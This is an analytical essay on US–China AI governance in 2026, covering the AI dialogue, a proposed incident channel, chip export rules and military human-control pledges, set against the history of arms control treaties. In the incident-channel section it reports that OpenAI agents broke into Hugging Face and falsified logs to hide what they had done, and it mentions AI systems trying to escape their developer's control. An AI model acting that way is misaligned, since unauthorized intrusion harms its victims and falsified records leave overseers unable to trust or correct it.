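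On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council about the dangers of AI. The Council is the only UN body that can order every state to act, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

China wants the UN to lead global AI governance. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to headquarter in Shanghai. Both proposals emphasise giving poorer countries a share of the technology, and neither would cap the power of AI systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated on 28 September 2026 that the UN should have the central role in a fairer system, and called talks with Washington an "important pathway" towards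 "AI for good and for all".

The proposals also serve China's interests. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, many developing countries want access to AI more than limits on it, and an organization based in Shanghai would give China influence that it lacks in groups of American allies. The United States had similarly mixed motives when it made its 1946 offer. China's interests help explain why the United States distrusts the proposed institutions, but are no reason to think they would work badly.

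### The September agreement in two versions

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and in 2026 the two governments added the subject to their trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the latest round had included the first AI dialogue under those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng led for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States. Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week, and on 26 September both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for AI incidents.

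Their accounts differ in several places.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Word for the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| First round of these talks | Due by November | Held in September, with the next in November |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | Closer coordination on safety, and AI always under human control |

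Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) gives the White House wording, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which the talks cover the "risks and benefits" of AI. The term "super intelligence" can mislead because the American government now uses it for AI in general, so a promise about it may concern the AI agents that companies already sell.

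In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In September he had suggested other subjects, including agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan contains no commitment to slow development.

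Both governments would gain from most of these exchanges, whichever country is ahead. If an American company copied a better Chinese method of catching dangerous behaviour in AI models, people in both countries would be safer. The exception is testing for abilities with military uses, because anyone with a good test can also use it to measure how close a model is to having those abilities.

### What an incident channel needs

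The channel is meant for cases such as an American company's AI agents accidentally breaking into a Chinese hospital's network. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

The company would first have to notice what its agents were doing and tell its own government, which can take time. The nearly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. OpenAI's technical report says the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US government might have spent a week truthfully denying any knowledge of the attack.

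Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would both need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules are poorly suited to this. A California law in force since January 2026 generally gives the biggest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the reports go to the state's emergency office, which has no role in diplomacy. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical networks an hour to report a serious cyber incident, but regulators wrote them for ordinary hacking and system failures.

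The governments would also have to agree on a threshold. Triolo thought one likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm. An agent that entered a Chinese government website and changed nothing would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Neither test would cover a system that tried and failed to escape its developer's control, although such an attempt might reveal more about the danger to humanity than a damaged hospital would. Two governments worried about attacks on each other have little reason to report it, and other countries would have to learn about it some other way.

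Someone also has to answer when the other government calls. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Triolo thought the AI channel would need technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both countries' leaders. As of September, the two governments had not said publicly what counted as an incident or who would staff the channel on each side.

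Protecting secrets may be the hardest requirement. To show that an intrusion was an accident, a government might have to explain which model did it, how it got in and why the safeguards failed, and the other side could use all of that. The other side would have little reason to believe a short assurance, since a real attacker would say the same. Soviet officials gave an innocent explanation for the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, and it was false. Logs are the evidence a government would most naturally offer, but the agents at Hugging Face falsified theirs. If both sides had already used a channel for small incidents, officials would have some basis for judging a message in a large one. This is a good reason for the routine contact that *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends.

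### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. American rules already barred Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips, so some had been renting them in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that the new rule targeted this practice. Chinese companies can still buy the weaker H200 chip under licence, but Bessent said they had ordered few because China was building its own chips.

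Beijing called the rule "economic coercion". Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China could also retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire later that month. Chipmakers need some of these minerals.

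The American government defends the chip controls as a way to keep its lead. They could also reduce the global danger if they left fewer developers able to train the most capable models. But they give China a stronger reason to build its own chips, and inspectors would have more trouble counting chips from a separate Chinese supply chain. When a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, the foreign provider has records that could help verify a future treaty. If the company moves the same work to Chinese chips at home, no foreign provider has those records. The controls may therefore slow Chinese companies now and make a verified agreement harder later.

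It also affects the incident channel. Chinese officials whose companies have just lost access to American computing power have less reason to tell Washington how a Chinese system failed, because Washington might use the information to justify further restrictions. Both governments say they can keep safety separate from competition, but this is harder because the September talks took place within the trade negotiations. Either side could use the dialogue as a bargaining chip in a dispute over tariffs or minerals.

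### Human control of military AI

At Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the United States and China to guard together against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

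The agreement Bessent described appears in none of the statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. Bessent may have described a real promise that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have turned Xi's general phrase about human control into something more definite. If he did the latter, China could later say that it had never agreed to the American version.

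In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed to a narrower rule that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations but is much vaguer. His wording leaves unclear whether it applies to all military decisions or only major ones. Neither government has explained how the rule would work or who would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

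A commander might approve a whole operation and let a machine choose each target, or might have to approve every strike. Even having to approve every strike could mean little. If software proposed 200 targets an hour to one officer, the officer would have 18 seconds for each, too little time to judge any of them.

Armies also have a reason to cut that time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. He feared that without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on the AI's advice. The United States is moving the same way. On 30 September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Satellites that can count missile silos cannot show whether a person or a program gave an order to fire, so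 each army would have to trust the other to accept a delay that might make it lose a battle.

The understanding still has some value because neither leader wants a machine to start a war by mistake. Their shared interest in avoiding this is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a mistake could kill the people who made it, and weaker for a drone attack on a ship.

### What each government says about slowing down

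Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. After Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead", and argued that stronger American models were the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones.

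Xinhua's September announcement and the Chinese account of Shenzhen, by contrast, contain neither a promise to slow development nor a refusal to do so. They mention managing risks and sharing benefits, which a country could do at any speed. China's domestic plans point towards speed, though. In August 2025 its cabinet set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A country could pursue such widespread use without racing to superintelligence, but the targets leave little room for a general slowdown.

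Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, explained the two positions by saying that China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Chan thought Trump's confidence in the American lead had made him more willing to talk. If both are right, a lead makes the leading country more willing to talk but doesn't give the other country a reason to accept limits. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

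### After Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported on 21 November that the two sides had set it for the 27th and were still preparing it through the trade talks. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026), treated it as still to come and wanted the next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a system.

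American and Chinese defence officials also continued to meet, discussing crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Their governments are working on a memorandum about preventing military accidents, but differing views within the American administration have slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries have had a formal arrangement for discussing accidents at sea since 1998. If they still struggle to agree on ships and aircraft, whose movements both can track, agreeing on a procedure for accidents involving AI will probably take more than a few rounds of talks.

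China has also looked for partners elsewhere, and in late November it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting a UN role in governing military AI, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad (2026). During the visit, the Dutch foreign minister opposed an American bill that would tighten limits on selling chip-making machines like ASML's to China.

On 30 November the American government warned companies that doing business in China had become riskier. The next day China accused it of "smearing" the country. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

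## What the cases share and where they differ

All five historical cases involved technologies that could harm people in every country, but the results ranged from a worldwide phase-out to no agreement. The table compares them on five questions and adds AI as of early December 2026. The leading states are the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) in the weapons cases, the main CFC-producing countries in the ozone case, and the United States and China for AI.

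| Case | Did the leading states think restraint served them? | Could outsiders see cheating? | What did the leading states have to give up? | What happened to states that refused or cheated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The Americans partly, Stalin no | Only with inspectors inside the Soviet Union | The American monopoly and the Soviet bomb programme | Nothing | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
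| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Often, but not always in time | No weapons they already had | Anything from nothing to sanctions and bombing | Nine nuclear states today |
| American and Russian arms treaties, 1972 to 2010 | Yes, until one of them changed its mind | Mostly, by satellite and later by inspection | City defences, and weapons they could spare | The other side could stop complying | Many limits held for years, but none remains |
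| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The Americans yes, Soviet leaders only in public | No | Weapons that a nuclear power hardly needed | Nothing | A widely accepted ban and a huge secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, the Americans first | Yes, in air samples, after some years | Chemicals with affordable substitutes | Loss of trade | 99.5 per cent of the chemicals phased out |
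| Limits on AI, 2026 | Neither government has acted as if it did | Large data centres yes, small ones probably not | Possibly a military lead and much economic growth | Nothing | Declarations, a dialogue and an incident channel |

Agreements worked best when the leading states thought restraint served them and could see whether others complied. Both conditions held for ozone, but neither fully held for the Baruch Plan in 1946. What states had to give up also mattered. The United States and the Soviet Union later gave up defences that worked poorly and missiles they could do without, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required each to give up the weapon it most wanted.

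Penalties are less clearly linked to success. The ozone treaty had the most reliable penalty and the best result, but the American and Russian treaties lasted for years with little to enforce them except the threat that the other side would stop complying too.

A government can also see restraint as serving its interests for reasons that have little to do with humanity's safety. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) names disarmament, stability and advantage as three aims of arms control, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued them together in the ABM Treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared that losing it would make war between them more likely. This gave the rest of the world some protection, but the two governments chose the terms.

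### Cases that break the pattern

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 although it could not see what Soviet laboratories were doing. Verification matters most when a cheater could gain something important, and Nixon thought nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack anyway. North Korea is the opposite exception, because it got a bomb even though inspectors caught it cheating early.

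The INF Treaty is hard to explain by national interest alone. The Soviet Union faced much the same American missiles in 1987 as when the first talks collapsed in 1983, yet Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. The main change was that the Soviet Union had a new leader, whose government had a different idea of what served the country.

The first question in the table is therefore open to the same charge of circularity as Sears's theory, because a government's signature alone does not show that it thought restraint served its interests. The evidence is better for ozone, where American officials estimated the benefits before they signed, and for the Baruch Plan, where Stalin had ordered his crash programme months before Baruch spoke. The pattern is less secure for the later arms treaties, because much of the evidence comes from the negotiations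 themselves.

### Inspections that expose too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even when both would save money by doing so, because of the trade-off between transparency and security that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

They work this out in a model of two states. One may arm in secret, and the other watches and offers a reward for restraint. Leaving out the small discount on later rounds, the first state keeps its promise if:

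*chance of discovery × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from the weapon − cost of trying*

Suppose a secret programme costs 1 per round and has a 10 per cent chance of success in each, so finishing it costs 10 on average. An agreement saves that 10, all of which can go to the state as its reward for complying. Success gives a cheater away, so monitors must catch programmes that have not yet succeeded. More decisive weapons require better monitoring. To deter cheating, monitors need at least a 33 per cent chance of catching such a programme in each round if the weapon would bring a gain of 50, and 89 per cent if it would bring 100.

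That alone need not prevent an agreement. In the model, if inspections revealed only cheating, rivals could always agree on some level of inspection, however tempting the weapon was. Agreements fail because inspections also reveal other things.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. One is the dispute between the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while helping his opponents, and the office that concealed Iraq's weapons work also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded,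 largely to end programmes that Iraq had already suspended.

The second setting is the period between the world wars, when the main success was limits on warships that did not need inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another".

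The same governments could not agree to limit armies or air forces. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. The naval limits saved money on large warships for more than a decade. But navies competed in cruisers until 1930, much as the superpowers later added warheads to the launchers that SALT I allowed. In 1934 Japan announced it would leave the Washington treaty.

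The third setting is the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", but then concluded that the United States could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. The INF Treaty used narrower checks. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

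This is good evidence that the trade-off is common, but weaker evidence of how much arming it caused, because the 40 per cent measures the size of the arms races in which the trade-off arose. The severity of the trade-off also depends on what leaders believe. Gorbachev's government accepted inspectors partly because it had decided that Soviet generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence, though the secrets themselves had changed much less than its view of them.

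### Telling a weapon from its civilian relative

How much an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. A weapon is easier to limit when outsiders can tell it from its civilian version and when armies and companies use it for only a few purposes, because an inspector then sees little else of value.

| | Few uses | Many uses across armies or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from the civilian version | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties checked by satellite, later with inspectors | Warships, tanks and combat aircraft: limits checked by spies or by restricted inspections |
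| Hard to tell from the civilian version | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and anti-satellite weapons: no limits on owning them. Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors |

A technology's place in this table can change. In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their long-range missile forces. The Soviet Union was launching its satellites with the same rockets from the same sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both missile and space launch facilities, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. Coe and Vaynman credit the success of SALT I to better satellites, but satellite photographs are also more useful when missiles and space rockets look different.

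A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. Two later rounds of talks also failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that inspections would disclose too much about other American systems.

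Chemical weapons are a hopeful exception, because armies had little use for them and governments accepted inspectors even though a huge civilian industry uses the same ingredients.

### What treaties achieve in general

These studies cover when governments reach agreements. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examines whether agreements change anything. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 reported enough detail to combine, giving 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

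Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was a means of enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. It concludes that new treaties without one are unlikely to be worth the effort. Smaller groups of negotiators also did better. In an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier put the favourable size at fewer than about five countries.

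Some of these findings match the cases. Trade treaties usually reward each member that complies, and the ozone treaty used trade penalties to keep its members in. Other findings seem to contradict the cases. Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from transparency or oversight, but the superpowers clearly relied on seeing each other's missiles. The most likely explanation is that "transparency" often means a government's reports about itself, which are very different from a rival's satellite photographs.

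The study also provides little evidence about American and Russian arms control, because it covers only treaties among more than two countries. A treaty may have had an effect even if the study did not find a significant one. The most widely accepted treaties, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, leave few non-members for comparison.

### What five cases cannot show

According to CSIS, sceptics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty argue that it "screens" countries more than it constrains them, because those that sign, like Sweden, have often already decided against a bomb. The same objection applies to the other cases. The United States had already given up biological weapons before it signed the convention, and the EPA thought that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost even if no other country did so. The treaties can still be useful, since a government that would act alone may act sooner or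 do more if others join. But counting compliant members overstates what a treaty achieved.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first missile treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention are also hardly three independent tests, because the same two governments negotiated them within about five years, during one thaw in the Cold War. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and five cases can cover at most five of them. No one can study a case in which control failed and everybody died, so the record is bound to look somewhat reassuring.

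Zaidi and Dafoe raise a similar problem about 1946, since it is a single episode and one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore advise readers to learn more from how officials formed beliefs and chose strategies than from how the episode ended. That is sensible advice for all five cases. It is also a reason to give more weight to findings about mechanisms, such as the danger of exposing targets to inspectors, than to a count of successes and failures.

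One mechanism has support from a larger set of data on nuclear weapons programmes, which Kaplow (2022) used in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* to study why states follow the rules against proliferation. He argues that each state is willing to comply only while others do, and that the record of past compliance helps it judge whether they are. Years with few violations make states more likely to comply, and signs of growing cheating make them more likely to cheat. If so, the treaty's 56-year record is an advantage that an agreement on AI would lack, and an early violation could do such an agreement unusual harm.

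### Whether rivalry defeats global framings

Sears thought that great powers usually fail to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity because they fear each other more. The cases support only part of this. Washington and Moscow were rivals when they signed all their Cold War treaties, and they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Vietnam War. Both successful and failed efforts also used language about a shared global danger. Baruch, whose plan failed, spoke of a choice between the quick and the dead, the Non-Proliferation Treaty opens by warning of the danger to all mankind, and the Shenzhen declaration of 2026 repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won.

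Sears's condition about a stable distribution of power fits these cases better. In 1946 the American nuclear monopoly was about to end, while by 1972 the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal and neither side expected to escape retaliation. AI looks unpromising under this condition because the American government fears losing its lead and the Chinese government seems to think it can catch up.

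Uchaev and Kvartalnov blame the system of sovereign states rather than rivalry. They argue that this system depends on the assumption that the future has no end. Anyone who warns that humanity's time may run out therefore challenges the system, and taking the warning seriously might mean replacing it. They think this is why leaders "eternalize" such dangers, and they trace the habit in the debates on atomic control in the 1940s and on climate change from 1987 to 1992. In an earlier article on nuclear weapons, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) argued that the habit also hides how severe the danger is, which makes nuclear war more likely.

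If rivalry is the main obstacle, as one theory holds, global framings should do better when it eases. Rivalry eased sharply between 1987 and 1992, yet the climate talks still ended in a convention without binding cuts, which favours Uchaev and Kvartalnov. But in those years the same governments, with the same attachment to sovereignty, agreed to eliminate CFCs. The obvious difference is that replacing CFCs was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could reply that few people expected ozone loss to end humanity, so the ozone talks never challenged anyone's assumptions about the future. Even so, the difference in cost explains both results without either theory.

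Rivalry still matters, but largely because it raises the price of restraint, since a state that gives up a weapon may lose a war.

### How far the lessons carry to AI

AI is among the hardest technologies to control. The same model can write software for a bank or for a cyberattack, and companies and armies are putting AI into almost everything they do. To enforce a ban that covered only military AI, inspectors would have to look deep inside systems that both sides want to keep secret.

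The draft agreements mostly avoid this by capping all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s could similarly have made cheating much easier to see by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. No government would have accepted such a ban. A cap on training would require less sacrifice, since people could keep using existing models, but nobody knows how much less.

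Governments could instead restrict what people do with AI, much as the Geneva Protocol restricts the use of biological weapons. Breaches would be easier to see, but others could respond only after someone had broken the rule. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack but would be useless against a system that nobody could switch off.

Zaidi and Dafoe warned in 2021 that nuclear history was in several ways a poor guide to AI. Some of the differences they listed have since changed.

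They expected private companies to push AI forward whatever governments did. Companies still lead, but they depend on chips from a few suppliers, which gives governments more leverage over them than this expectation implies. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies is an example. Private ownership could also help with verification. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening where civilian firms own the sites and no military secrets are nearby. That advantage would shrink if armies moved their AI into the same data centres.

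AI's broad economic value already set it apart from the other cases in 2021, and the difference has since grown. Nuclear power was only a prospect in 1946, so the Baruch Plan asked nobody to give up an existing industry. By 2026 Trump was citing AI's value as a reason to keep regulation moderate. The ozone case offers little encouragement for AI, because chemical companies had a substitute to sell.

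Zaidi and Dafoe also pointed out that everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas the dangers of AI seemed subtle or fantastic. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made one of those dangers concrete. It was much less vivid than Hiroshima, though it may have made the incident channel easier to justify. But a vivid disaster is neither sufficient nor necessary for agreement. The Baruch Plan failed despite Hiroshima, and biologists turned against mirror-image bacteria before anyone had made any.

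Zaidi and Dafoe thought relations between the great powers were more favourable than in 1946, because they were less zero-sum and the powers knew more about each other. The United States and China probably do still know more about each other than the great powers did in 1946. But it was easier to believe that relations were less zero-sum before Russia invaded Ukraine and Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips.

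The most serious difference is in military value. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, and Zaidi and Dafoe saw no comparable plateau for AI. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence could survive superintelligence, AI's military value may level off too. A plateau would not be enough to end a race, since both superpowers could retaliate by the mid-1960s and global arsenals kept growing for another twenty years. Without a plateau, the gain from cheating keeps rising, and in Coe and Vaynman's model monitoring has to become nearly certain to catch it. Governments could manage with less intrusive inspections if they agreed on limits while they still expected only modest gains from cheating, instead of waiting until each believed the next system would be decisive.
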